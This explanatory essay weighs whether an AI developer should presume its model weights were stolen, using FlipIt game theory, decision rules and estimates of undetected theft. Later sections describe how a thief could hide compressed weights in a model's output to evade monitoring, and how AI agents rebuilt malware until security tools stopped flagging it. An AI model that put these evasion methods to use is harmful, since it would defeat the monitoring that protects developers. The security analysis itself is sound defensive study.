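FlipIt, a game devised by van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest, expresses the engineers' rule mathematically. An attacker and a defender compete for control of something valuable, such as the key to a server. Either can take control at any moment, but each move has a cost, and neither can see when the other has moved. Each player's score is the share of time it spends in control, minus the average cost of its moves. The defender gets no alarm when it loses control, but it can renew control on a schedule.

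Suppose a developer changes a server's keys every 30 days and an attacker steals the current keys every 90 days. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Each theft can fall at any point between two changes, so the attacker keeps control for 15 days on average. With one theft every 90 days, that is 15/90, or one sixth of the time. The formula that van Dijk and colleagues derive gives the same answer. If the defender moves at a rate of $\alpha_0$ and the attacker at a rate of $\alpha_1$, and the defender moves at least as often, the attacker's share of the time is

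$$\frac{\alpha_1}{2\alpha_0} = \frac{1/90}{2 \times 1/30} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

Changing the keys every 15 days would halve this to one twelfth. But each change also costs something. If it costs the developer as much as losing control for one day, the developer's score with a 30-day schedule is

$$1 - \frac{1}{6} - \frac{1}{30} = 0.80.$$

The score rises to 0.85 with a 15-day schedule. With a 5-day schedule it falls to about 0.77, because the developer spends more on new keys than it gains in security.

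The attacker has costs too. Suppose each theft costs the attacker as much as ten days of control are worth. When the developer changes its keys every 30 days, the attacker gains 15 days for the price of ten. When it changes them every 15 days, the attacker gains only seven and a half days for the same price and does better to give up. A defender can thus drive an attacker away without ever detecting one, provided that renewal is cheap enough. (The timing needs an element of chance, because an attacker who learns the schedule can strike just after each change.)

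Changing every key doesn't stop a thief from running a stolen copy of the weights. Van Dijk and colleagues apply their FlipIt game to attackers who want lasting control of a system. They set aside those who break in for "a one-time mission", which is much closer to copying a file.

A developer can't replace stolen weights the way it would replace a stolen key, but it can build a better model, which leaves the thief with an out-of-date copy. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, which anyone can download, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. This suggests that, at that pace, a thief who stole the best model would have an advantage in hacking over people with free models for perhaps half a year. The copy would still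 be just as capable of harm after that, but so would the free models.

FlipIt's advice to move fast is also awkward for a cautious developer, because developing models quickly means joining the race that the pause was meant to slow. The game is more useful as a guide to changing keys. Changing them often makes everyone safer, and may make it harder for a thief who has copied one checkpoint to return for the next.

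*FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, also assumes that a determined attacker can take over a system completely, and treats limiting the damage as the remaining problem. A developer that presumes its weights were stolen can try to limit the damage in several ways, but these conflict with one another.

### What to do about a presumed theft

The obvious response to a rival with the same model is to build a better one quickly. This makes most sense if the theft was a single event, because the developer can then pull ahead of a thief who has only the old model. If the thief still has access, it will take each new model too, and the developer's work will speed up both of them. A developer that strongly believes its model was stolen can therefore conclude that racing is futile. Harris and Harris worry about continuing access of this kind, and describe a scenario in which a laboratory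 gets close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and China then steals what it needs and sabotages the laboratory's further work. They think that laboratories hoping to win by going as fast as possible are quite possibly deluded, and they want much better security first.

Presumed theft can also be a reason to seek an agreement to slow down. If neither side can keep a lead for long, neither gives up much by agreeing. But a company can't make such an agreement with a foreign state, and a state that denies having the model will be reluctant to accept limits on its use. A government could also threaten to punish theft. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority in AI security. Deterrence might make a state hesitate to steal again, though it wouldn't recover a copy already stolen.

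A developer could also take the less dramatic step of preparing for misuse. It could give software companies early access to its model so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their software before a thief exploits them, or it could warn a government about what the model can do. RAND's researchers call planning for a stolen model important, although they left it outside their study. Much of this work will still be useful if the weights turn out not to have been stolen, because AISI's figures suggest that free models with similar hacking abilities will appear within months.

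### Whether presumed theft makes protection pointless

A developer that presumes theft might also stop guarding the model, since there seems little point in protecting a secret that a rival already knows. RAND accepts a similar argument for public models, because securing particular copies has no value once anyone can download the model. The question is whether the same holds when a single rival has a secret copy.

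Security is usually still worth maintaining after a theft, partly because the developer keeps working. A rival that copied a model in July doesn't have the checkpoint the developer finishes in October or the new model it starts training in November. The July copy is a shrinking share of the developer's work. If the developer relaxes its security because of the July theft, it may lose the later models as well, and with them the chance to pull ahead again.

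The rival may also lack the methods behind the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. It reports that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief without the newest techniques would have to make up the difference with its own chips or research. Weights do reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so guarding the next model also helps protect those techniques.

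These methods are harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. It may have lost many of them already, which somewhat strengthens the argument for giving up. But methods also change, so a thief who read last year's documents would still want the current ones.

Even if a state's intelligence service has got past SL3, a criminal gang may not be able to. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an article on developers' safety claims, argues for SL3 on current models because criminals might otherwise steal the weights and publish them. Anyone who obtained such a model could probably remove its safeguards cheaply. Ladish says his research group stripped the safety training from Llama 2, a much weaker model, for a few hundred dollars. He also suspects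 that people willing to steal a powerful model are unlikely to be careful with it.

One state having a model is very different from everyone having it, because the risk of catastrophe grows with the number of holders. Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with the model in a given year. With 100 holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 63%. These figures are invented, and real holders differ a great deal. A government that wants to limit the damage can also threaten or bargain with one state more easily than a hundred unknown groups.

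The difference may not last, however. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that China promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them. If a Chinese laboratory used stolen weights to improve its own model and then released that model, many of the stolen abilities would become public without an obvious copy of the original. The committee also concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Better security for the weights would do little to stop distillation.

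These facts strengthen the best argument for relaxing protection, which is that strict protection is expensive and slows research. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strictest protection of methods to require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Such rules would slow everyone's work, including safety research. The article on safeguards advises a safety-focused company against adopting SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would then outpace it. If a rival already has the model and will soon release something similar, a developer could accept all this expense and delay and protect almost nothing.

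How far this argument goes depends on what is left to lose. Suppose that guarding a model for a year costs 4 units and has a 30% chance of preventing a theft that would otherwise happen. A first theft would do 100 units of harm, and a further theft by somebody else would do 20. (These figures, too, are invented.) Even if the developer thinks it 90% likely that a rival already has a copy, the harm it can expect to prevent is

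$$0.3 \times (0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 20) = 8.4.$$

That benefit is more than twice the cost of protection. About a third of it comes from the 10% chance that the model is still secret, which a developer would overlook if it treated the presumed theft as certain. The rest comes from keeping the model away from other thieves.

If there were no other potential thieves, the expected benefit would drop to $0.3 \times 0.1 \times 100 = 3$, and protection would no longer be worth 4. If the developer had published the model, the benefit would be zero, as RAND's researchers say. The argument for relaxing protection therefore holds for an old model whose abilities are already widely available, or will be very soon. It is much weaker for a new model, and the calculation does not yet include the later checkpoints and methods that the same security measures protect. A developer that presumes theft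 could reasonably spend less on protecting last year's model and use the savings to protect the next one.

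## The view that plans should hold up in both cases

A developer does badly if it relies on its lead when a rival has the weights, or if it presumes theft when nobody took them. On a third view, it can instead look for a plan that turns out tolerably in both cases, even if that plan isn't the best one for either.

The argument for a plan that works tolerably whether or not the model was stolen is strongest when nobody can find out which is true, because any probability of theft is then partly a guess. Two careful managers could read the same security logs and put the chance of theft at 0.2 and 0.9. If the company adopts a plan that suits only one manager's estimate, it does badly whenever that manager is wrong. Both might accept a plan that does tolerably either way without settling their disagreement.

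A middle course is also easier to change. After a one-month delay, a developer can extend the delay to four months or go back to capability work. It can't recover the time lost to a four-month pause or undo the harm already done by a poorly tested model it rushed out.

### Three plans and their losses

Whether a tolerable plan exists depends on the losses under each plan. The developer that has just finished a model and believes it is six months ahead can choose among three plans. It can use the lead to do four months of safety work before starting on the next model. It can race, cutting the safety work short and starting on the next model at once. Or it can hedge by delaying for one month while it tightens security and searches for evidence of a theft. The losses below are invented.

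| Plan | Loss if the weights are secret | Loss if a rival has them |
|---|---|---|
| Spend the lead | 10 | 60 |
| Race | 40 | 45 |
| Hedge | 20 | 50 |

These are total losses, so they include harm that the developer can't avoid. Even the best response to a theft leaves it with a loss of 45. The gaps between spending and racing are the same as in the earlier example. Racing needlessly adds 30 to the developer's loss, and pausing after a theft adds 15. Hedging is the only new plan. It is never the best plan in hindsight, since spending beats it by 10 if the weights are secret and racing beats it by 5 if they aren't.

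Suppose first that the developer is willing to name a probability of theft, $p$. The expected losses are

$$\text{spend: } 10(1-p) + 60p = 10 + 50p$$

$$\text{hedge: } 20(1-p) + 50p = 20 + 30p$$

$$\text{race: } 40(1-p) + 45p = 40 + 5p.$$

Spending the lead and hedging have equal expected losses when $10 + 50p = 20 + 30p$, at $p = 0.5$. Hedging and racing have equal expected losses when $20 + 30p = 40 + 5p$, at $p = 0.8$. The developer should therefore spend the lead if it puts the chance of theft below 0.5, hedge between 0.5 and 0.8, and race above 0.8. Without the option of hedging, it would switch from spending to racing at $p = 2/3$.

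Hedging's advantage is small, though. It is greatest at a probability of two thirds, where hedging has an expected loss of 40 and the other two plans have about 43.3. A developer that trusted its own estimate would gain at most 3.3 units from having the option to hedge.

Hedging is worth more to a developer that doubts its estimate. Suppose managers put the probability of theft at 0.2, but someone with better information would have put it at 0.9. At 0.9, the expected loss is 55 for spending the lead, 47 for hedging and 44.5 for racing. Spending the lead would therefore be 10.5 units worse than racing, the best plan, while hedging would be only 2.5 units worse.

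### Avoiding the worst loss

Some decision rules don't require a probability. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the plan whose worst result is least bad. In the table, the worst results are 60 for spending, 50 for hedging and 45 for racing, so a developer that followed Wald's rule would race.

The rule takes no account of how likely the worst result is, though it may look like caution. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) gives the example of a man who wonders whether his ladder is defective. A new ladder would cost him 1 unit. Using the old one would gain him 1 unit if it is sound, but he would lose 10 through injury if it isn't. If he cares only about the worst result, he throws the ladder away no matter how many tests suggest that it is sound, because any imperfect test leaves some risk of injury.

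A developer following the same rule would race whatever its investigators found, so it would have no use for the search. Racing limits its loss to 45. If it sometimes held back after a reassuring search, its expected loss in the event of theft would rise above 45, unless the search never missed a theft.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, offer a compromise between naming one probability and naming none. They start from an experiment with two urns of 100 balls each. One has 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the subject isn't told the mixture in the other. The subject wins $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn at random. People tend not to mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn whose contents they know. No single probability can explain this, because if they thought red less likely than one half in the unknown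 urn, they should prefer to bet on black from that urn.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the subject knows too little about the unknown urn to settle on one probability, so the subject considers a set of them and judges each bet by its expected value under the least favourable one. If the chance of red could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a $100 bet on red is worth only $30 by this standard, and so is a bet on black. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour is worth $50, because it gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn's mixture. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this kind of gain hedging, and they derive their rule partly from the assumption that people never object to it.

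For the developer, the least favourable probability is the highest in its range, because a theft makes every plan in the table worse. If its range for $p$ is 0.3 to 0.7, it should compare expected losses at 0.7. Spending the lead then has an expected loss of 45, racing 43.5 and hedging 41, so it hedges. If its range is 0.1 to 0.4, it compares them at 0.4 and spends the lead.

If the developer is less certain and widens the range to between 0.1 and 0.9, it must compare the plans at 0.9, where racing has the lowest expected loss. A developer that knew nothing would use a range from 0 to 1, which is the same as following Wald's rule, and would race too. So under this rule, the less a developer knows about whether a theft has happened, the more reason it has to act as if one had. People who want to avoid a needless race can't rely on this rule unless they have some reason to rule out the highest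 probabilities.

Managers can still use a set of probabilities to narrow the choice without worst-case reasoning. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats a choice as objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set. Hedging beats racing at every probability from 0.3 to 0.7, so even managers who disagree within that range can rule out a race. They can't settle between hedging and spending this way, because the better plan changes at 0.5. That choice depends on how they feel about uncertainty, or on better evidence.

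### Minimising the largest regret

Wald's rule leads to racing because it counts all the harm from a theft, including harm that no plan could prevent. Savage instead proposed comparing plans by their regret, which he called "loss".

The best plan loses 10 if the weights are secret and 45 if a rival has them. Subtracting each figure from its column gives every plan's regret in that case.

| Plan | Regret if the weights are secret | Regret if a rival has them | Largest regret |
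|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the lead | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Race | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Hedge | 10 | 5 | 10 |

A developer that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should hedge. Whether or not the model was stolen, the developer will then do at most 10 units worse than if it had known. Limiting regret in this way is probably what people most directly mean by a plan that holds up in both cases.

Savage thought the rule reasonable only when its largest regret is small compared with the regret other serious options could bring, in cases that aren't close to incredible. A person could then say to a critic with a rival plan, "I may be wrong, but I can't be wrong by much," and the critic couldn't say the same. In the table, hedging has a largest regret of 10, compared with 30 for racing and 15 for spending, so it meets this standard well against racing but less well against spending.

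The requirement that neither case be close to incredible also matters, because the rule does not use probabilities. Savage gives the example of a bet at even odds that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. A person who applied the rule strictly would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although hardly anyone in the 1950s would have thought the bet a good one. Likewise, a developer following the rule would hedge even if there were only a 1% chance that its model had been stolen. Its expected loss would be 20.3, compared with 10.5 if it spent the lead.

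Savage also suggested using the rule in groups whose members want the same things but disagree about the facts, and a company's managers may be such a group. For the two managers who put the chance of theft at 0.2 and 0.9, the table below shows how much worse each would judge a plan to be than the one they consider best.

| Plan | Manager who says 0.2 | Manager who says 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Spend the lead | 0 | 10.5 |
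| Race | 21 | 0 |
| Hedge | 6 | 2.5 |

Neither manager would hedge if the decision were theirs alone, but neither thinks hedging is a serious mistake. If the company spends the lead or races, one of them will think it has made a much bigger mistake. This gives a board a reason to hedge even if everyone can name a probability that the model was stolen.

Savage called the group version "flagrantly undemocratic" because the number of people who hold an opinion makes no difference. If nine managers said 0.2 and one said 0.9, the company would still hedge, even though spending the lead would be better by the managers' average judgement. The method also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which opinions are reasonable enough to count.

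### An extra option that changes the answer

The standard objection to minimising regret, which Savage credits to Herman Chernoff, is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a university problem set, illustrates this with desserts. A diner offered chocolate cake, lemon cake or ice cream picks chocolate cake. When the waiter says the ice cream has run out, the diner switches to lemon cake. This seems irrational, because the diner was never going to have the ice cream.

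The developer can do the same thing. Suppose somebody proposes spending all six months on safety work. If the weights are secret, this plan loses 0, because the model gets the fullest testing and the developer is still level with its rival at the end. If a rival already has the weights, it loses 100. The other three plans' losses don't change, but the best available result when the weights are secret is now 0 instead of 10, so the developer has to recalculate every regret in that column.

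| Plan | Regret if the weights are secret | Regret if a rival has them | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend all six months | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Spend four months | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Race | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Hedge | 20 | 5 | 20 |

Under the rule, the developer should now pause for four months instead of hedging, even though nobody has learned anything new about thefts or about what hedging would achieve. The new plan has the highest maximum regret, so nobody following the rule would adopt it, but adding it to the list doubles the maximum regret from hedging. A manager who wanted a four-month pause could therefore get one by proposing a six-month pause that nobody would accept.

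(Savage's full version of the rule lets people choose by lot, which doesn't remove the problem. With the original three plans, the smallest largest regret comes from a lottery with a one in four chance of spending and a three in four chance of hedging. Adding the six-month plan reverses these chances.)

Comparing expected losses doesn't have this flaw. The six-month plan's expected loss is $100p$, the lowest of the four when $p$ is below 0.2. Above 0.2, the developer should choose as before, switching to hedging at 0.5 and to racing at 0.8.

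Savage accepted that Chernoff's objection would defeat any claim that the rule picks out the best plan. He offered it only as a rule of thumb for people who are too unsure of their probabilities to say what is best. He also thought the switch was natural in a group. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might hear that goose was available too, and compromise on duck. But by the second edition of his book, he listed rules of this kind among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

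Other rules have flaws too. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight properties that a good rule should have and notes that none of the commonly used rules has all eight. A developer could reasonably calculate its regrets as a check on a plan, but it shouldn't let them decide the matter unless it has also considered which options to compare.

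### Testing the plan instead of the prediction

Researchers at RAND have developed a more practical approach called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it for policymakers when the future is too uncertain for ordinary forecasting. Analysts start with the plans and stress-test each one against a very large number of plausible futures (Lempert, 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*), whereas they would usually describe the most likely future first and then look for the best plan for it.

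An earlier book from RAND, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, explains the method in more detail. Analysts assemble a set of futures as varied as the known facts allow. They look for a plan that does "well enough" across them instead of one that is ideal for a single forecast. They then use computers to search for futures in which the plan fails. If they find one, they change the plan or accept the risk. They also prefer plans that people can revise as new information comes in.

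The book allows probabilities but advises anyone who uses them to ask how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. The developer would then ask whether $p$ could plausibly be below 0.5 and whether it could plausibly be above 0.8. These two questions are more manageable than the vague question of whether a theft happened.

The losses should be tested in the same way, because they are also invented numbers. The most important is the loss from racing after a theft, which the original table sets at 45, slightly below the loss of 50 from hedging. But a developer that raced might end up worse off than one that hedged. A thief with continuing access would take each new model too. Gekker and colleagues also warn that stolen weights could make racing between countries worse, in which case both sides might soon be running powerful models that neither had tested properly. Suppose, then,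 that the loss from racing after a theft is 70.

| Plan | Loss if the weights are secret | Loss if a rival has them |
|---|---|---|
| Spend the lead | 10 | 60 |
| Race | 40 | 70 |
| Hedge | 20 | 50 |

Hedging now beats racing by 20 whether or not the model was stolen. Spending the lead also beats racing, by 30 if the model was not stolen and by 10 if it was. Even a developer certain of a theft would therefore have no reason to race. A developer should spend the lead if $p$ is below 0.5 and hedge if $p$ is above it.

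The new figures make a false belief in theft less harmful. A developer wrongly convinced of a theft would now hedge and lose 10 more than it needed to, whereas with the original figures it would race and lose 30 more. The danger of racing on a false belief therefore came from the assumed payoff of racing. It arises only if racing is the right response to a real theft, or if managers think it is.

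Hedging becomes better in both cases once racing after a theft loses more than 50, so the loss needn't reach 70. The original figure was only 5 units below that threshold. Two people could argue for months about whether a rival has the weights when their disagreement is about those 5 units. They may do better to discuss what a race would achieve, which they can study without knowing any foreign state's secrets.

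### A separate presumption for each decision

The most developed version of this view gives each decision its own assumption about theft, rather than using one plan for everything, because a wrong assumption does different damage in each decision. The developer guards the weights as if they were still secret, paces its safety work as if its lead might be gone, and prepares for misuse as if others already had the model's capabilities.

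A person can prepare for several outcomes while holding one opinion about how likely each is. Savage points out that few people would buy life insurance for the coming year if they always acted on their best estimate of when they will die. A healthy woman of 40 may insure her life for the next year and also pay into a pension that she can't touch for 25 years. Both decisions fit the same opinion about her chances, because dying uninsured would harm her children and growing old without a pension would harm her.

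The developer can reason in the same way, using one probability of theft for every decision. Each decision still has its own break-even probability, which depends on the relative losses from the two errors. The figures below are invented, except for the middle row, which follows from the loss table.

| Decision | Extra loss from wrongly presuming theft | Extra loss from wrongly presuming secrecy | Break-even probability |
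|---|---|---|---|
| How closely to guard the weights | 80 | 10 | 0.89 |
| How long to pause | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| How much to prepare for misuse | 5 | 45 | 0.10 |

A developer that wrongly assumes its model was stolen may guard the weights less closely and lose a model that was still secret. If it instead wrongly assumes the model is secret, it wastes some money and slows its staff for less benefit than it expected. It should therefore keep guarding the weights unless it is about 90% sure that a rival has them, and perhaps even then, since protection is often still worth having after a theft.

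This part of the proposal also covers improvements in security. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model and tries to send the weights to an accomplice. This is hard to do unnoticed because the weights are very large and what a model does and sends out is largely predictable, but the attacker can hide the weights in the ordinary traffic generated by the enormous number of requests customers send each day. The study doesn't cover other routes, such as an employee's laptop or the theft of the machine itself. Verifying inference would be useful to a developer whether or not it believed a model was stolen last year, because it protects the next model too.

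The middle row compares hedging with spending the lead. If the weights are secret, hedging loses 10 more than spending, and if a rival has them, spending loses 10 more than hedging. The developer should therefore shorten its pause once it thinks theft is more likely than not. With the original figures, it should still race only if it puts the chance of theft above 0.8.

The consequences of the two wrong assumptions differ most for misuse. A developer that helps hospitals and software companies prepare for an attack that never comes has spent some money and time. If it doesn't help them and somebody is already using the model, they will be unprepared when the attack comes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, thieves wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a company. In this example, the preparation is worthwhile once the chance of theft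 exceeds 10%.

If the developer puts the chance of theft at 0.6, all three parts of the proposal apply. The developer guards the weights because the estimate is below 0.89, hedges on the pause because it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and prepares for misuse because it is above 0.10.

At 0.2, though, the developer should still guard the weights and prepare for misuse, but it should spend its lead instead of hedging. So the advice on pacing is the least secure part of the proposal. A supporter could answer that what matters for pacing is whether the lead is gone, and that it can go without a theft. A rival may have caught up through distillation or through its own research. If there is a 0.2 chance of theft and an independent 0.4 chance that the rival has caught up in some other way, the chance that the lead is gone is

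$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.52,$$

which is just enough to justify hedging, if losing the lead does the same harm however it happens. The same answer works even better for misuse, since openly available models may match a stolen one within months.

Using one probability also makes it harder for managers to choose whatever belief suits them. A company might tell its board that theft is very unlikely when it wants credit for a long pause, and tell a government that theft is very likely when it wants money for security. Each claim could sound reasonable on its own. If managers had to write down one estimate or range before making any of the decisions, other people could check whether the decisions were consistent with it.

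The three decisions aren't completely independent, however. A developer that gives software companies early access to its model so that they can fix weaknesses in their software also gives a thief more places to break in. Tighter security takes engineers away from safety work, and a search for evidence may need the same engineers. When one decision changes the consequences of another, the developer should compare whole packages of measures. Calculating a separate break-even point for each decision is a reasonable shortcut when these effects are small, but could mislead the developer when they are large.

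### What hedging costs

One objection to hedging is that it guarantees a mistake. In the original table, a developer that hedges and later learns whether its model was stolen will always find that another plan would have been better. The same is true of most insurance, and isn't a good reason to go without it. But insurance can be too expensive, so it matters how much a developer can give up by hedging before it stops being worthwhile.

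Spending and racing have the same expected loss, about 43.3, when the chance of theft is two thirds. Hedging has its best chance of beating both plans there, so if it can't lose less than 43.3, it can't be the best plan at any probability. If it loses 50 after a theft, it must lose less than 30 when the weights are secret. In the table, that loss is 20, which leaves some room for error. The estimate of 50 has less room, because hedging would never be the best plan if it lost 55 after a theft.

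A short delay could easily lead to a larger loss than expected, because shortening a delay doesn't always reduce its benefit proportionally. If the important safety tests take three months, a developer that delays for one month gets almost nothing from them and still gives its rival a month. Its loss when the weights are secret would then be close to the 40 it would suffer by racing, well above the limit of 30. A developer should therefore know what safety work it can finish in the time before it hedges.

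The developer can also reduce the harm by treating the hedge as the start of a plan that it will revise. If it decides in advance what it will do after the month, it may be able to use the month as the first part of a four-month pause. Without a plan, it may keep hedging long after the evidence has changed, because a middle position is comfortable and nobody has to admit to a mistake. Hedging for a year because of a suspicion would do harm that the table doesn't include.

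### What staff and rivals may conclude

Another objection is that other people will try to infer what the developer believes from what it does. Staff who see a sudden security review and a shortened pause may conclude that the model has been stolen, and then become less careful or push to race. A rival that hasn't stolen the model might expect the developer to speed up and do so first, while one that has stolen it might notice the search and hide the evidence.

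These reactions could cancel much of the benefit. If a rival's response raised the cost of hedging when the weights are secret by 10 units, to 30, hedging would no longer be the best plan at any probability. Separate presumptions may also confuse people. An engineer told in the same week that the weights are secret and that the lead may be gone could reasonably wonder what the company believes.

The developer can avoid most of this by making the measures routine. If it delayed for a month, reviewed its security and searched its logs after every major model, nobody could tell from these steps whether it suspected a theft, just as a regular fire drill doesn't make people think the building is on fire. The drawback is that it would sometimes hedge when its own estimate favored using up its lead. It can also tell its staff plainly that it doesn't know whether a theft has happened, and explain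 why it is guarding the weights anyway.

Amodei's public assurance that no security incident caused Anthropic's 2026 postponement was useful at the time. But if a company gives such an assurance about one delay and says nothing about the next, people will take the silence as a sign of an incident. A developer that expects to hedge one day might do better to publish in advance its rule for deciding how long to wait, and never comment on its reasons for a particular delay.

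## How likely an unnoticed theft is, and whether it could be found out

Whichever assumption a developer makes, it needs to estimate how likely it is that its weights were stolen without anyone noticing. Most developers can start from the fact that nobody has found any sign of a theft. How much that should reassure them depends on how likely they were to notice one.

### How much silence proves

Suppose managers think there is a 60% chance that some state has tried to copy the model, and that such an attempt would succeed half the time. They then put the probability of theft at 0.3 before they consider whether anyone would have noticed. (Both figures are invented, although a developer at roughly SL3 can't expect to stop a determined state.)

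Suppose that 300 of 1,000 developers in this position have had their models stolen. The detection probability is the chance that somebody would have noticed a theft by now. If it is 0.5, then 150 of the 300 know about the theft and the other 150 have seen no sign of it. The 700 developers whose models were not stolen have also seen no sign of theft. That makes 850 developers who have seen nothing, and 150 of them, or about 18%, have had their models stolen.

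Writing $p$ for the starting probability and $d$ for the detection probability, the same count gives

$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{no sign of one}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

The numerator is the share of developers that were robbed and did not detect it. The denominator is all developers except the share $pd$ that detected a theft. If $d$ is only 0.1, the answer is 0.27/0.97, or about 0.28, so detecting nothing hardly lowers the probability of theft from 0.3.

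| Detection probability | Probability of theft after silence, starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.015 |

A developer's chance of noticing a theft can change what it should do. With the original losses in the three-plan example, it should spend its lead when the probability of theft is below 0.5 and hedge when it is between 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose two developers both start at 0.6 and detect no theft. The one that would notice half of all thefts should lower its estimate to 0.43, so it can spend its lead. The one that would notice a tenth of them should lower its estimate only to 0.57, so it should hedge.

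Silence is weaker evidence against theft for outsiders than for the developer, because a developer that discovers a theft may not announce it. If the developer would notice half of all thefts and disclose half of those it noticed, the public would have a 0.25 chance of learning of a theft. Someone who initially put the probability of theft at 0.3 would then lower it to about 0.24 after hearing nothing.

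The formula also assumes no false alarms. Security teams see odd logins and unexplained transfers all the time, and most turn out to be harmless. A team that has learned to dismiss them may also dismiss signs of a real theft, which would make $d$ lower than the quality of its equipment suggests.

### What a developer might notice

No outsider can look up a developer's detection probability, but the sheer size of the weights gives a way to estimate part of it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model a thief who has taken over a server and hides the weights in its ordinary traffic, in this case in the model's answers to fake customer accounts. The number of days this takes is

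$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s},$$

where $M$ is the size of the model in bits, $c$ is the fraction left after compression, $E$ is the number of bits that each user receives per day, $N$ is the number of fake accounts, and $s$ is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the chance of being caught is $h$ on any given day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability $(1-h)^T$.

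Brown and colleagues use figures meant to resemble a theft of GPT-4. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters, which take up 28.8 trillion bits. The thief has 200,000 accounts, hides data in a tenth of the output, and runs a 0.1% risk of detection each day. If each user receives ten pages of text a day (240,000 bits), the thief can move 4.8 billion bits a day and needs 6,000 days. Compressing the weights to one thirty-second of their size cuts this to about 188 days. Their formula gives the following results for text alone and for text with one image per user per day.

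| What users receive | Weights | Days needed | Chance of catching the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Full size | 6,000 | 99.8% |
| Text | Compressed | 188 | 17% |
| Text and images | Full size | 118 | 11% |
| Text and images | Compressed | 4 | 0.4% |

Suppose a developer in the second row puts the chance that someone has made such an attempt at 0.3. If it sees no sign of one, it should still put the chance that a thief succeeded at 0.26. In the first row, the same developer could almost ignore this kind of theft.

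Compression makes the stolen model worse, at least at first. Brown and colleagues shrank a small public model, Qwen2-1.5B, from the usual 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. At 0.58 bits, close to the compression assumed in the table, the score fell to 48.4, while guessing would score about 25. Larger models may lose less. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters changed very little even at 0.1 bits each, though nobody fully tested what that model could still do.

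The daily risk of 0.1% is an assumption, and every figure in the last column depends on it. The risk also stays the same however much data the thief moves, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation, so a thief who moved data quickly would probably run a higher risk than the table shows. But the calculation also assumes that the developer strictly limits and inspects everything leaving its servers. Without such limits, the thief could send the file out much faster. The calculation doesn't cover an employee who carries the file out on a USB drive.

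Recent intrusions at other companies suggest that attackers can work quickly and take a lot of data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used its Claude models to break in. In one case, they began stealing data in bulk within hours of first getting in. In another, they took more than a terabyte, which is over a quarter of the size of the full-size model in the table. These criminals told their victims because they wanted a ransom, but a spy would keep the theft secret.

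The same document describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products had flagged its malware, and rebuilt it until none did. Anthropic considers the operation consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the group blamed for the SolarWinds breach. A method like this lowers $d$ for every organisation that relies on recognising known malware. Anthropic could see the operation only because the operators used its models rather than one on their own machines, so its cases are weak evidence of how often intruders escape notice.

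A thief with a 0.1% chance of being caught each day would have a 35% chance of being caught over 14 months, which is how long the SolarWinds attackers stayed inside a network. But a thief who has finished copying the model can leave. After that, another month without signs of theft is hardly any evidence of safety, unless the developer spends it searching old logs.

### What a list of known attempts would reveal

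Khanna sent letters dated 30 September 2026 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. According to Alper, he asked the companies about known attempts to steal their weights and for details of their defences against this kind of theft.

The number of known attempts is hard to interpret without those details. Suppose a company reports nine attempts, all of which it stopped. If it catches 90% of attempts, it probably missed one, but if it catches half, it probably missed nine. A company that reports no attempts may have attracted no thieves or may have very poor monitoring, and a member of Congress reading its answer couldn't tell which.

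It would help more to know how each attempt was found, how long the intruder had been inside by then, and whether the company's own staff or outsiders noticed it first. If outsiders found most of the intruders, the company has probably missed others that no outsider happened to find.

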